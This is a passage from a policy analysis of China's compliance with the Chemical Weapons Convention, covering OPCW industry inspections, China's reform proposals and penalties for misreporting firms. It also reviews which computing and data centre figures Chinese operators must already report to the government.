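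Only an inspection finding of "uncertainty" suggests that a country may be breaking the Convention, and according to the guide, these findings are very rare. The OPCW recorded none in 2024, in China or anywhere else, so for that year, at least, outsiders don't have to rely on China's own assurance that it was complying.

The most serious grade covers missing records as well as denied access. China might therefore receive it because an innocent Schedule 3 plant had discarded its logs after keeping them for the one year that China requires.

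Chinese plants have probably received findings of the lesser grades. Worldwide, more than half of the inspections in 2024 led to a request for fuller information in the declaration, and most Chinese plants are OCPFs, which commonly have trouble with product codes. MIIT's 2025 standards include a procedure for correcting a declaration in response to an OPCW report, which suggests that China does receive such reports. China may also have received some of the 11 more serious findings made in 2024, but the OPCW doesn't say which countries they concerned.

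China's claim is believable if it means that no inspection has ended with the OPCW unable to confirm compliance, but it is almost certainly false if it means that inspectors have found every Chinese declaration accurate. Nobody outside the OPCW and the Chinese government can check either version over the whole period, because the inspection reports are confidential. Plants have a legitimate interest in that confidentiality, since a report can contain details a competitor would want.

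China could publish how many of its 508 inspections received each grade without naming any plants. Its 2015 and 2016 reports break the inspections down by year, type of chemical and province, but leave out the results.

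## On what terms has China accepted inspection of its industry?

China agreed to routine inspections of its chemical plants when it ratified the Convention in 1997. In its official papers since then, it has argued about how many inspections there should be and who should decide, but not about whether to allow them. China has been much warier of challenge inspections, which start with another country's accusation.

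### Why China joined

China signed the Convention in January 1993. Its legislature's standing committee approved ratification in 1996, and China completed ratification on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty entered into force. The United States also ratified on 25 April.

Joining the Convention brought China a benefit specific to its situation. It gained a legal claim on Japan, which had abandoned chemical weapons on Chinese territory, and an international organisation to supervise their destruction. The Convention requires a state that abandoned chemical weapons in another member's territory to destroy them. By 2023, searchers had found Japanese weapons at more than 120 places in 18 Chinese provinces, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

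Staying out would also have hurt China's chemical trade. From April 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and they could sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only with a guarantee about how the chemicals would be used. A Chinese textile works that imported thiodiglycol for its dyes would have lost its suppliers in every member state.

China had a reason to ratify before the first conference of members in May 1997, which elected the Executive Council and began to settle how inspections would work. Four of Asia's nine Council seats normally go to the states with the region's largest chemical industries, so China could expect a lasting say in those decisions. China ratified on the same day as the United States, which suggests that it also didn't want to accept inspections that the Americans had avoided, though the date alone can't prove this. The trade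 penalties don't explain the timing, because the ban on Schedule 2 trade was still three years away.

### The search of the Yinhe

During the negotiations, China wanted tighter limits on challenge inspections than the final treaty contains. When it ratified the treaty, it declared that other countries must not abuse these inspections or use them to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons.

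China had recently faced a false accusation. In the summer of 1993, the United States claimed that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride can be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. China denied the claim. The ship waited in international waters for about three weeks before Saudi officials searched it in the port of Dammam, with American experts present. They found neither chemical, but the United States refused to apologise.

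This inspection took place before the Convention entered into force, so the OPCW did not conduct it. It showed China that an inspection could clear it of a false charge, but also that a powerful accuser could be wrong and face few consequences.

China's *Position Paper* (2003), written for the first of the conferences that review the treaty every five years or so, demands penalties for such mistakes. It calls challenge inspections an important deterrent, but says that states that abuse them should bear the "political, legal and economic consequences". The treaty only requires the Council to consider whether such a state should pay some of the inspection's cost. The paper doesn't mention the Yinhe, but it proposes a penalty that China failed to get in 1993.

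Routine inspections involve no accusation, which probably made hundreds of them easier for China to accept than a single challenge inspection would have been.

### What China argued in 2003 and 2008

In 2003 China wanted the OPCW to concentrate on existing chemical weapons, including those Japan had abandoned. Industry inspections would come after that, and Schedule 1 facilities would get the most visits and plants making discrete organic chemicals (DOCs) the fewest. China also wanted a fair geographical spread of inspections. It argued that a plant in a country with few inspectable plants may pose a higher risk than one in a country with many.

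China's *Position Paper* (2008) goes further on other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), the ordinary plants that make up most of China's list. It says they "pose the lowest risk to the Convention" and that members should consider this when deciding how many to inspect. China had more inspectable sites than any other member, so it had an obvious interest in this ranking. The ranking is still defensible, because an aspirin factory is further from making a nerve agent than a plant that already handles a close precursor.

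The case for spending inspection money on chemical weapons rather than industry has weakened. The United States destroyed the last declared national stockpile in 2023, and the Japanese weapons in China are now the main destruction job left.

In both papers, China also tried to limit what the Secretariat could decide alone. In 2003 it said changes to site selection needed the Council's approval, and in 2008 it said changes to the selection of OCPFs needed consensus, which would let any member, including China, block them.

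The number of inspections China receives depends heavily on how the Secretariat selects plants. When OCPF inspections began in 2000, the Secretariat first picked a country, giving each an equal chance, and then picked a plant there, according to an OPCW presentation. In 2022, 79 countries had inspectable sites and the Secretariat's full plan had 162 OCPF inspections, so the old method would have given each country about two on average. China received an average of 11 a year in 2015 and 2016, under a newer method that takes more account of the plants themselves.

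Members have never agreed on a permanent method. OPCW (2011) describes the version the Secretariat introduced in 2007 as an interim measure until they do. That version's replacement was still officially interim in 2023.

### What China proposed in 2023

By 2023, China had a longer list of requests. They would affect the number of visits it receives in very different ways.

**Less burden on companies.** China says that reforms should not add to the burden on industry. It wants simpler procedures, especially for sequential inspections, in which a team visits one site after another on the same trip. Simpler procedures would make each visit easier for companies but wouldn't reduce the number of visits, and might increase it if the OPCW used the savings for more inspections.

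**China wants inspectors to have less "arbitrary discretion".** It also wants clearer standards for grading inspection results and a better way to settle disagreements, and it wants members to approve any temporary measures the Secretariat takes. These changes would not directly affect the number of inspections.

China also suggests that repeat visits to OCPFs focus on plants that have changed significantly and on those whose first inspection ended in one of the two more serious grades, an "uncertainty" or an "issue requiring further attention". A plant with a clean first report would then be less likely to be inspected again. The effect on the total number of inspections in China would be small, because only 16 of the 162 OCPF inspections in the 2022 plan were repeat visits.

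China has proposed that the OPCW make fewer repeat visits to 2B04 plants, which handle the Schedule 2 phosphorus compounds that go into newer flame retardants. China argues that these chemicals now have so many civilian uses that the OPCW should reassess the risk at the plants. This proposal would probably do the most to reduce inspections in China.

Schedule 2 inspections don't count towards China's limit of 20 visits a year to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. China received 33 industry inspections a year for three years in a row, according to its *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation* (2025). If 20 of them fell under the limit, up to 13 were at Schedule 2 sites, compared with 7 in 2015 and 8 in 2016. The growth in China's inspections is therefore coming from Schedule 2 sites, which have no national limit.

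If 2B04 plants' share of China's 13 Schedule 2 visits is roughly the same as their share of Schedule 2 sites worldwide, they receive about 8 of those visits. Inspecting these plants half as often would then reduce China's total by four visits a year, to 29.

China is right that a chemical's growing use in ordinary products makes any one plant that handles it more likely to be legitimate. But the compounds in 2B04 still have a phosphorus atom bonded to a small carbon group, as do the nerve agents sarin and VX. A larger market also gives a cheat more places to hide. The best version of China's proposal would cut visits only to plants that just mix a finished flame retardant into plastic, not to those with the equipment to make the compounds.

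China wants geographical balance to be the main factor in choosing which OCPFs to inspect, and cites the treaty in support. The treaty lists geographical distribution first among the factors, but doesn't give it more weight than the others.

China also suggests counting an OCPF as uninspected again once enough time has passed since its first inspection. This would put plants in smaller countries back among those the Secretariat is most likely to pick. How far it would reduce visits to China depends on how the Secretariat treats countries that are about to run out of uninspected plants.

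### The tipping point

The Secretariat gives priority to OCPFs that inspectors have never visited. This worked well while most countries had unvisited OCPFs, but many small countries have nearly run out of them. The Secretariat uses the term "tipping point" for the moment when only about 30 countries have any left. China's 2023 paper put that moment five to eight years away.

OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) shows that the plants still to be inspected are spread unevenly across countries. The Secretariat scores each plant's relevance with an algorithm called A15, then splits each country's uninspected plants into thirds by relevance. About 70 per cent of inspections are of plants in the top third. More than half of the 79 countries had no plants left in that third, while four had between 50 and 350 each.

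According to the report, four or five countries will still have many uninspected plants when the others have none left. It doesn't name them, but China is almost certainly one. At 11 OCPF visits a year, inspectors would need around 110 years to visit all 1,211 OCPFs China declared in 2015, even if they never visited one twice.

If nothing changed, the lottery would pick more and more plants in those few countries. When it picks more plants in one country than that country's limit allows, the Secretariat moves the extra inspections to other countries. China was already at its limit of 20 in 2015 and 2016, so the tipping point can't increase its Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections, though it could increase them for a large country still below its limit.

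The limit also weakens the effect of China's geographical proposals. If the lottery picks 40 sites in China, the Secretariat can inspect only 20 of them, so new weights that cut the number picked to 30 would still leave China with 20 inspections. China would get fewer inspections only if the new weights brought the number picked below 20, as a return to something like the equal-chance method probably would.

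### Should inspectors follow risk or geography?

China's 2003 argument about countries with few plants is stronger than it first appears. Suppose one country has 5 declared plants, another has 1,200, and each government hides weapons work at one of them. A random visit has a one in five chance of reaching the right plant in the first country and a one in 1,200 chance in the second. If the two governments are equally likely to cheat, an extra visit to the country with fewer plants is therefore far more likely to find weapons work.

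Spreading visits evenly also has a drawback. On the same numbers, even 20 random visits to different plants in the large country would have less than a 2 per cent chance of reaching the one that was cheating. Cutting those visits would make cheating even safer for a large state, which could make more weapons than a small one.

Better targeting would help with both problems, and the OPCW Secretariat has asked for it. Its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020) says that relevance scores have almost no effect on which plant the Secretariat picks within a pool. In 2019, plants with high scores made up 35 per cent of the top pool and received 34.5 per cent of the inspections from it, about what random selection would have given them. Plants with low scores made up 8 per cent of the pool but received nearly 18 per cent of the inspections.

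One likely cause is that the Secretariat ranks plants within each country, so a small country's best-scoring plant goes into the top pool even if it would rank near the bottom in China. The method therefore already trades some targeting for geographical spread.

The Secretariat recommended changing the calculation to favour the most relevant plants, and repeated the recommendation in OPCW (2021). Its 2023 report describes the same weakness but concludes that the method achieves its goals. High-scoring plants made up 22 per cent of inspectable OCPFs that year but 40 per cent of planned inspections, so the division into pools does direct inspectors towards relevant plants.

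Secretariat officials also share some of China's concern about geography. Members want at least 50 per cent, and preferably 60 per cent, of the countries with inspectable industry to have inspections each year, and the 2022 plan reached 53 per cent. But the Secretariat thinks countries with more plants should expect more inspections. Asian countries had 59 per cent of the inspectable OCPFs in the 2022 plan and 51 per cent of the inspections, so Asia, the region with the most plants, was already getting fewer inspections than its share of plants would imply.

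Other governments want stronger inspections too, though they don't always propose a formula for choosing plants. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* calls on members to strengthen and update verification, including at the 2028 review conference. Better targeting wouldn't necessarily send more inspectors to China, because the limit would still apply, but it could send them to plants where they would learn more.

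### Inspections during the pandemic

Covid-19 interrupted inspections everywhere. The Secretariat carried out only 38 OCPF inspections in 2021, according to OPCW (2022), although it had budgeted for 162.

OPCW inspections of China's chemical industry appear to have almost stopped in 2020 and 2021. China counted 75 industry inspections from 2018 to 2022, including 15 in 2022. If it received 28 in each of 2018 and 2019, as it did in 2016, only about four took place in 2020 and 2021 combined.

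In early 2022 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reached a temporary arrangement with the OPCW Secretariat. China received 14 Schedule 2 inspections and one Schedule 1 inspection that year. The Schedule 2 inspections were nearly twice the annual number before the pandemic, so they probably cleared part of a backlog. The ministry lists no visits to Schedule 3 sites or other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) in 2022. Inspections of all types returned to their normal level in early 2023.

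China made several concessions to allow the inspections. According to its 2023 position paper, it received inspectors in two consecutive weeks, let teams travel between provinces to inspect one Schedule 2 site after another, opened five temporary points of entry and admitted teams during public holidays. These were real efforts at a time when China had some of the world's strictest travel rules. They also show that the treaty's power is limited, because although a member has no right to refuse a routine inspection, inspectors still needed China's cooperation to enter the country. Most of its declared plants could not be inspected for a year or more.

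### Voting against the budget

China opposes some of the OPCW's other work much more strongly than it opposes industry inspections. In June 2018, the organisation's members directed it to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. China and 23 other members voted against this, arguing that the Convention doesn't give the OPCW this power.

The OPCW's budget pays for those investigations, and China voted against it for five years in a row from 2018. The budget also pays for industry inspections, but China said it objected to the Syrian work. China still contributed money, and in November 2025 it described itself as the OPCW's second-largest contributor and called its financial support "considerable and stable".

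The dispute has made China value consensus more. China's *Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025) complains that members increasingly settle disagreements by voting. If they voted on a new way to choose plants for inspection, China could be outvoted, as it was over Syria.

### The conferences of 2025 and 2026

At the November 2025 conference, China called for reform of industry inspections to make them more effective and better suited to the modern chemical industry. In its position paper, China asked members to consider "specific measures" but named none. The 2023 paper is still the best guide to what China wants.

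The Chinese delegation also said China's more than 500 industry inspections had not produced "a single issue requiring further attention". If it meant the official grade of that name, the claim is much stronger than saying inspectors had never doubted China's compliance. Inspectors worldwide recorded 11 such issues in 200 inspections in 2024. At that rate, 500 inspections would produce about 27, so a record of zero would be remarkable.

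The delegation may have meant that no such issue was still open. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (Shen, 2026), from March 2026, reports more than 540 inspections with "zero outstanding issue recorded", which fits that reading. On that reading, Chinese plants may have had serious errors in their declarations and corrected them, whereas the first reading means that no plant has ever had one.

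The 2025 statement's figure of 33 inspections a year also suggests that China's published total of industry inspections for the end of 2024 leaves out about two dozen of a kind that its April 2023 total included.

At the November 2026 conference, China concentrated on the chemical weapons Japan had abandoned. It held an event attended by more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and warned that Japan might miss the 2027 deadline for destroying the weapons. Xinhua's Chinese-language report says the delegation also raised the issue in the general debate and mentions no new proposal on industry inspections. In March, Shen had asked the OPCW to strengthen its monitoring of Japan's destruction work, so China does want tougher verification when the obligation falls on another country.

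## What happens to firms that hide or misreport?

A Chinese company that hides its chemical output from the government risks a fine of at most 50,000 yuan, and often much less. Officials check companies, but mainly the ones they already know about. The system probably works as well as it does because most chemical companies lose very little by reporting honestly. The reports are therefore weak evidence of what information China could get from companies with a strong reason to refuse.

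### What a company gains by hiding

A company that makes an ordinary organic chemical such as aspirin needs some staff time each winter to report honestly. Its figures stay confidential, and the chance of an OPCW visit in any given year is only about 1 per cent. Few managers would risk even a small fine to avoid honest reporting.

A company has a stronger motive to hide or misreport its output if an honest report would expose other wrongdoing. If it makes glyphosate without a production licence, for example, it can't report its output without admitting the offence. If it has understated its output to the tax office, it will want its other reports to match. Neither company has anything to do with chemical weapons, but both would test whether China can make companies report. The published totals don't show how many such companies exist, or how many of them report.

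### Two companies out of eleven

Chongqing, a municipality of more than 30 million people in south-west China, planned to check two of its monitored-chemicals companies between June and September 2025. The city's industry commission set the share at 18 per cent, which implies a list of about 11 companies. Officials pick both the companies and the inspectors at random, while the commission's discipline and legal offices supervise.

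The inspectors hear a briefing from the company, look around the site, and go through its records and ledgers. They tell the company what they found and listen to its defence. If it has to fix something, they check again later. The plan lists reporting as a possible inspection subject, along with permits, internal rules, record-keeping and readiness for an OPCW inspection. But the commission picks only some subjects for the mandatory checklist, so a company could pass without anyone examining the figures it reported.

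At this rate, each company on the list has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one check in five years. An ordinary organic chemical plant in China has about a 4 per cent chance of an OPCW inspection over the same period. If other provinces check as often as Chongqing, a company that files false figures is much more likely to face a check by local officials than an OPCW inspection.

Eleven companies is surprisingly few for Chongqing, which has a large chemical industry. China's 1,450 declared sites average about 47 for each of the mainland's 31 provinces and province-level cities. Some companies own several sites, which explains part of the difference. The commission may also draw only from companies that hold licences, in which case the makers of products like aspirin would face no random checks. Or it may not know about some companies.

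Like the OPCW's lottery, Chongqing's draw can only pick companies on the list. One provision of the plan could reach unlisted companies, because it has officials skip the draw and investigate immediately when a member of the public reports a specific violation.

Some regions have had to work on the list of companies itself. In April 2019, Xinjiang's industry department, which supervised many small, scattered companies, gave its local offices less than four weeks to list them in a table. For each company, the offices had to record what it made or used, how much it could produce, when its equipment started up, and who filed its reports.

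Local offices had to count companies of every size that dealt with chemicals in the first three categories or with PSF chemicals. For other Category 4 chemicals, they only had to count companies "above scale", a Chinese statistical term that usually means industrial companies with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan.

This cut-off is based on revenue, while the Convention's is based on tonnes produced. A company that made and sold 500 tonnes of an organic chemical a year at 20,000 yuan a tonne would have had revenue of only 10 million yuan, too little to be included in Xinjiang's table, even though it made more than twice the 200 tonnes at which China must declare a site. It would still have had to report, but officials would have been less likely to notice if it didn't.

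### What a false report costs in Shanghai

The national rules mostly set maximum fines. In November 2021 Shanghai's industry commission issued a scale of fines for officials to apply in typical cases. It is valid until the end of 2026.

| Violation | If the company corrects it by the deadline | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting late | 10,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan |
| Deliberately falsifying, omitting or concealing data | 20,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |
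| Refusing to report | No fine listed | 40,000 yuan |
| Failing to keep production records | Warning | Warning and 20,000 yuan |
| Refusing or obstructing an OPCW inspection | Warning | Warning and 10,000 yuan |
| Making Category 2, Category 3 or PSF chemicals without a licence, up to the scale's thresholds | No fine listed | 80,000 yuan |
| The same, above those thresholds | No fine listed | 130,000 yuan |

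Officials can adjust these amounts. Suppose a Shanghai company makes 220 tonnes of aspirin, deliberately reports 190, and corrects the figure after an inspector finds the discrepancy. It would pay 20,000 yuan. If it also told officials about something they hadn't discovered, the fine would drop to 15,000. If it had instead destroyed its production logs and obstructed the inspectors, it would pay the maximum of 50,000.

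Shanghai also treats a false report as more serious if it causes China to fail an international inspection, but that factor alone adds only 5,000 yuan (about US$700) to the fine. The fine for obstructing an OPCW inspection is higher if the obstruction has serious consequences, but even then it is only 30,000 yuan.

Shanghai's scale has no fine for false or missing data unless the company acted deliberately. Order 48 had dropped that condition from the national rules, so Shanghai has in effect brought it back. This is fair to a manager who misunderstood a product code, but it also lets a dishonest manager claim to have made a mistake.

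Unlicensed production carries a higher fine, but only if the company ignores an order to correct the violation. A company caught making glyphosate without a licence can avoid the fine by stopping in time. The scale of fines also confirms that the licence has no minimum tonnage, because it includes a fine for unlicensed producers below the Convention's 30-tonne threshold for PSF chemicals.

The scale doesn't show that Shanghai often punishes chemical companies. A 2013 city policy calls for scales like this, so the commission might have written one even if it had never imposed a fine.

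Prison is possible in the most serious cases. The UN Security Council's 1540 Committee tracks what states do to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. For failures to account for chemical production, its matrix for China lists the 50,000-yuan fine and several articles of the Criminal Law. Those articles cover conduct that endangers the public, such as illegally making or storing poisons, so a prosecutor would struggle to use them against a manager who only failed to declare 100 tonnes of aspirin.

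### Who could lose a licence

A halt in production would hurt a company far more than any of these fines. Suppose a company sells 10,000 tonnes of glyphosate a year at 25,000 yuan a tonne, for annual sales of 250 million yuan. The maximum fine for hiding data is less than two hours of those sales. Losing its licence for a month would cost the company more than 20 million yuan in sales, over 400 times the fine.

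Only companies that need a licence face that loss. These are producers of Category 2, Category 3 and PSF chemicals, and companies that trade or use Category 2 chemicals. A false report alone might not block a renewal, but a manager whose whole business depends on MIIT's approval every five years probably doesn't want to take that risk.

The Chinese government therefore has the most leverage over the companies whose chemicals are closest to weapons. This makes sense for a disarmament treaty, but the operators of many plants on China's list risk little more than a small fine.

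### Why published cases prove little

Under Order 48, the authorities must publicise penalties as the law requires, but published examples involving monitored chemicals are hard to find. This doesn't show that penalties are rare, because notices can be spread across the websites of many provinces and cities, and Chongqing may withhold check results that contain state or commercial secrets.

Even if fines were rare, weak detection could explain it as well as good compliance could. Suppose two of Chongqing's 11 companies file false figures, and inspectors always notice when they visit. With two checks a year, the city would catch a false report only about once every three years.

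Leniency would also keep the number down. Under Chongqing's 2021 general rules on penalties, officials don't punish a minor violation if the company corrects it promptly and it caused no harm. They also generally can't punish a violation that has gone undiscovered for two years. With two of 11 companies drawn each year, a company has about a two in three chance of not being drawn in that time, though repeating a false figure every year might keep restarting the two-year period.

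The best evidence would be the results of all the checks, including those that found nothing wrong. If a province checked 50 companies and found accurate figures at 48, that would be much stronger evidence of compliance than a list of fines. Chongqing has promised to publish its results, but it checks two companies a year, so a useful sample would take decades.

China's environmental authorities have published comparable cases under separate rules, which require companies to notify them before making a chemical that is new to the Chinese market. ChemLinked's *China Punishes Three Manufacturers Violating New Chemical Notification Obligations* names the companies and their fines:

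- Jiangsu Liside New Material: 20,000 yuan
- Shandong Sihuan Pharmaceutical: 15,000 yuan
- Jinan Shenghong Pharmaceutical Technology: 10,000 yuan

The maximum fine under those rules was 30,000 yuan, which ChemLinked thought was too low to be an effective deterrent. It also said the announcement caused a sensation in the industry, so publishing a company's name may have some effect even when the fine is small. These cases show that Chinese officials do punish chemical companies for missing paperwork, with fines about the same size as Shanghai's for late or false reports.

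A more recent case shows how officials can find a very small undeclared activity. In 2026, the environment bureau in Xuchang, Henan province, searched a national database of pollution permits for drug-ingredient makers that dealt with new chemicals. It found a mention of making a new chemical in the permit of one company, Xuchang Shengyi New Materials Technology. In May, officials investigated and found from the company's production ledger that it had made 300 kg of 9-bromoanthracene over eight days in October 2024. The company could not provide the required registration papers.

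This chemical is a DOC, and 300 kg is less than one six-hundredth of the amount at which China must declare a plant making it. Provincial industry departments could run the same kind of search for plants that don't report under the Convention, and a plant making hundreds of tonnes should be easier to spot. But the Xuchang company had disclosed the activity in its permit, and officials still took 19 months to act. A company that also hid its product from the environmental authorities would not turn up in the search.

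### Selling weapons ingredients abroad

Companies that helped another country make chemical weapons would have had far more to hide than an aspirin maker. In May 1997, about three weeks after the Convention took effect, the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies, five Chinese citizens and a Hong Kong company for aiding Iran's chemical weapons programme. The US government said it had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

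China protested the sanctions. In October 2002 it also introduced export controls on some chemicals that the Convention doesn't list, and on related equipment and technology. This suggests the government saw gaps in its own rules, whatever it thought of the American accusations.

If the accusations were correct, the Chinese government either didn't know what these companies were selling or chose not to stop them. But the United States had been wrong about the Yinhe four years earlier, so its sanctions don't prove that the companies made the sales.

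The 1997 case is also weak evidence of how honestly plants report today. Any sales behind those first sanctions took place before China's reporting under the Convention had properly started. A company can also tell the truth about how much it makes while lying about who will use the product. The case is more relevant to China's trade figures.

Small traders have been another problem. In September 2010, according to NTI, China's public security ministry and MIIT banned individuals from selling ingredients for illegal drugs online, because drug traders were using the internet to buy and sell anonymously. NTI points out that someone could get ingredients for chemical weapons in the same way. An individual selling online might never appear in MIIT's reporting system, although the factory that made the chemical should.

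### The Xiangshui explosion

On 21 March 2019, an explosion at the Tianjiayi Chemical plant in Xiangshui county, Jiangsu, killed 78 people. The State Council's inquiry concluded that the company had illegally stored chemical waste in a warehouse for years and deliberately concealed it from the authorities, and that the waste had overheated and caught fire. The inquiry also blamed officials for poor supervision and consultants for false safety and environmental assessments.

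This case is more directly relevant to treaty reporting than the export cases, because Tianjiayi was an ordinary organic chemical producer. Its main product, a phenylenediamine, contains no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, so the company, like the aspirin maker, needed no special production licence for it.

Tianjiayi hid its waste even though officials visited the plant. National safety inspectors listed 13 hazards there in early 2018, and the waste was still in the warehouse a year later. A company that can hide a large, dangerous stockpile from officials with the power to shut it down can probably hide a few hundred tonnes of output from a provincial reviewer who sees only its forms.

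However, Tianjiayi had a much stronger motive to hide information than most companies that report under the Convention. Proper disposal of hazardous waste is expensive, so the company saved money for as long as it hid the waste. A company saves almost nothing by leaving a few hundred tonnes of aspirin out of its annual report. The finding about waste also doesn't show that Tianjiayi lied about its production.

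Still, a company that lies about its waste may have to lie about its output too. A plant that makes more product usually makes more waste, so if the company reports 10 tonnes of waste instead of 100 but gives its true output, an official who compares the two figures will become suspicious. The simplest way to avoid this is to use the same false output figure everywhere, including in the report for the Convention. A province comparing the company's documents would then find that they agreed.

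In November 2020 Chinese courts convicted 53 people over the explosion and sentenced Tianjiayi's general manager to 20 years in prison. His crimes included illegally storing explosives, an offence under one of the Criminal Law articles that the 1540 Committee lists. His sentence gives other managers a good reason not to hide dangerous waste, but much less reason to report production accurately, because a false production figure is unlikely to kill anyone.

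## What must Chinese data centre operators already report?

Chinese data centre operators already tell the government how much power they use, how many server racks they run and how much computing capacity they have. In 2025 the government also asked them how many chips they had. But they report these figures to several agencies under different rules, and no rule seems to require a regular report of which chips are at each site, who rents them and which large AI models are trained on them.

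China also has no general AI law that could create such a duty. On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on such a law, according to a Chinese industry digest.

### Registering the data centre

MIIT has surveyed data centres several times since 2022. In the survey for 2024, Shanghai's industry commission (2025) gave operators one week to register each centre with more than 100 standard racks on a national system called the China Computing Platform.

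A standard rack here means 2.5 kilowatts of power, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. A server with eight high-end AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a centre at the threshold could hold roughly 200 such chips, far fewer than a leading company uses to train a model.

For the 2023 survey, Shanghai's industry commission (2024) still had companies email a form and post a stamped paper copy. It used separate forms for centres in use, under construction and planned, and for small "edge" sites. Two years earlier, the commission (2022) also asked district officials to look for data centres in their industrial parks, which could turn up operators that hadn't come forward.

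The notice for the 2024 survey doesn't specify a penalty or cite the Statistics Law. It isn't clear that an operator could be fined for ignoring the survey, but doing so might annoy officials whose approval it needs for other things.

### The survey that counted chips

In 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration (NDA), the agency in charge of data policy, ordered a broader national survey. Shanghai's notice for the survey covers ordinary and AI computing centres, whether built, under construction or planned. Operators had to report data as of midnight on 31 March 2025, including computing capacity, racks, investment, the number of chips and the share made in China.

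This comes closest to a compute declaration, but the notice's list of contents doesn't mention chip models. If a site reports 10,000 chips, 60 per cent of them Chinese, the other 4,000 could be several years old or nearly new. Officials could narrow this down by dividing the site's capacity by its number of chips, but a mix of old and new chips could give the same average as a set of identical chips.

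Under the notice, companies are responsible for their figures and normally can't change them after filing. The notice provides for tracing bad data and holding people accountable, but it doesn't seem to set a fine. Its stated purpose is to help the government plan computing infrastructure and match supply with demand. The survey may have been a one-off.

### The yearly return with a fine behind it

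The NDA also runs a yearly survey of data resources, which is compulsory under the Statistics Law. The survey rules took effect in January 2025 and run until January 2028. By 28 February, companies report the previous year's figures, including their total computing capacity in TFLOPS (trillions of calculations a second).

Fines can be larger than the 50,000-yuan maximum for hiding chemical output. Article 44 of the Statistics Law, as quoted in Beijing's rules for digital economy statistics, allows fines of up to 100,000 yuan for refusing to report or giving false figures, and of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan in serious cases.

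However, the survey misses many compute operators. It covers a list of state-owned companies run by the central government. Other technology companies must take part only if they earn at least 20 million yuan a year from their main business and spend at least 10 per cent of that on developing data technology and products. A large private company that rents out data centre space but does little research might not have to take part.

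Companies in other industries take part if they have revenue of at least 100 million yuan and their own data centre or private cloud storage. Their form has no line for computing capacity, so a private carmaker with a large AI cluster would have to report how many terabytes of data it used to train AI, but not the cluster's computing capacity.

The figures that companies do report are also hard to interpret, because the rules don't specify the numerical precision of the calculations. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 312 TFLOPS for the 16-bit calculations common in AI training, but only 19.5 TFLOPS for standard 32-bit ones, so two companies with identical chips could report figures that differ by a factor of 16.

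Central state companies must also report the share of their servers that are for AI, while private technology companies must report the share of their storage space that is on AI servers. If a private technology company has 50 AI servers and 50 storage servers, and the storage servers hold 90 per cent of its disk space, it would report an AI share of 10 per cent, although half its servers are for AI.

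The form for central state companies has an automatic check that the capacity in TFLOPS is at least as large as the AI percentage, although the two numbers are unrelated. The survey is about data, and its designers probably didn't think much about chips.

The Statistics Law also bars officials from disclosing information in the answers that identifies a company, or from using it for anything other than statistics.

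### Licences and energy

A company that rents out data centre space or computing power generally needs a telecom licence. MIIT's 2017 licensing rules require licence holders to report every year on their business, network construction and staff. Under the Telecommunications Regulations, a company that operates without a licence can be fined three to five times its illegal income. A company that builds a data centre only for its own use doesn't sell a telecom service, so it generally wouldn't have to file these reports.

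The licence matters for other schemes too. To join Shanghai's voluntary list of recommended AI service suppliers, for example, computing suppliers must hold a data centre or internet service licence and connect to the city's system for monitoring energy efficiency.

Energy rules cover large data centres whether or not they sell to others. A large project goes through an energy review before construction, and officials can stop a project that breaks mandatory energy standards. A 2024 national plan for greener data centres calls for stricter energy and water requirements for new projects.

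Once a data centre is running, the Energy Conservation Law requires its operator to file a yearly report if the centre uses more energy in a year than 10,000 tonnes of coal would provide. That threshold equals a constant load of roughly 4 to 9 megawatts, depending on how officials convert electricity use into tonnes of coal. A company that files a false report or no report faces a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan if it doesn't correct the problem by the deadline it is given.

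Officials also check some centres directly. Shanghai's industry commission (2026) included computing facilities above 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts, in that year's energy checks, and gave companies until 11 September to submit their own reports. Under MIIT's handbook for these checks, companies examine themselves before officials review the results. The checks focus on energy use and power usage effectiveness (PUE), a centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses.

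Electricity use is difficult to hide, so these reports could help officials find a large centre that hadn't registered. Officials could learn little from them about the equipment inside, because a 10-megawatt centre could hold thousands of AI chips or none.

### Registering algorithms and AI services

Companies that offer certain algorithms or generative AI services to the public must register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The duty applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies must register algorithms within ten working days after the service starts.

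To register a generative AI service, a company applies through the provincial internet office and has to pass its review before the national office makes the final decision. According to Guangzhou's registration guide, the company describes its algorithm and training data and submits a safety assessment, test accounts and a list of blocked keywords. A company that only builds on another company's registered model follows a simpler procedure and doesn't need to submit the safety assessment.

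The guide doesn't require the number of chips or the amount of computing used in training. The national standard on the security of generative AI services, in force since November 2025, has sections on training data, models and safety measures, but none on computing capacity. The regulator wants to know what a model might say to the public, so it has little need for figures on computing. A company that trains a very large model and uses it only internally doesn't have to register it.

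Under the rules on algorithms, a provider that fails to file can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct this or if the case is serious.

### Platforms that share computing power

China is also building platforms that show where computing power is available and direct customers to it. By the end of March 2026, a national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS), according to CGTN (2026). That was about 73 per cent of the national total.

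Joining seems to be voluntary, at least in Shanghai, which invited computing suppliers to become partners of its platforms in 2026. Suppliers that join must connect their systems and report the type and scale of their resources. In return they get access to customers, which is a good reason to join for a cloud company but not for a company that needs all its chips itself.

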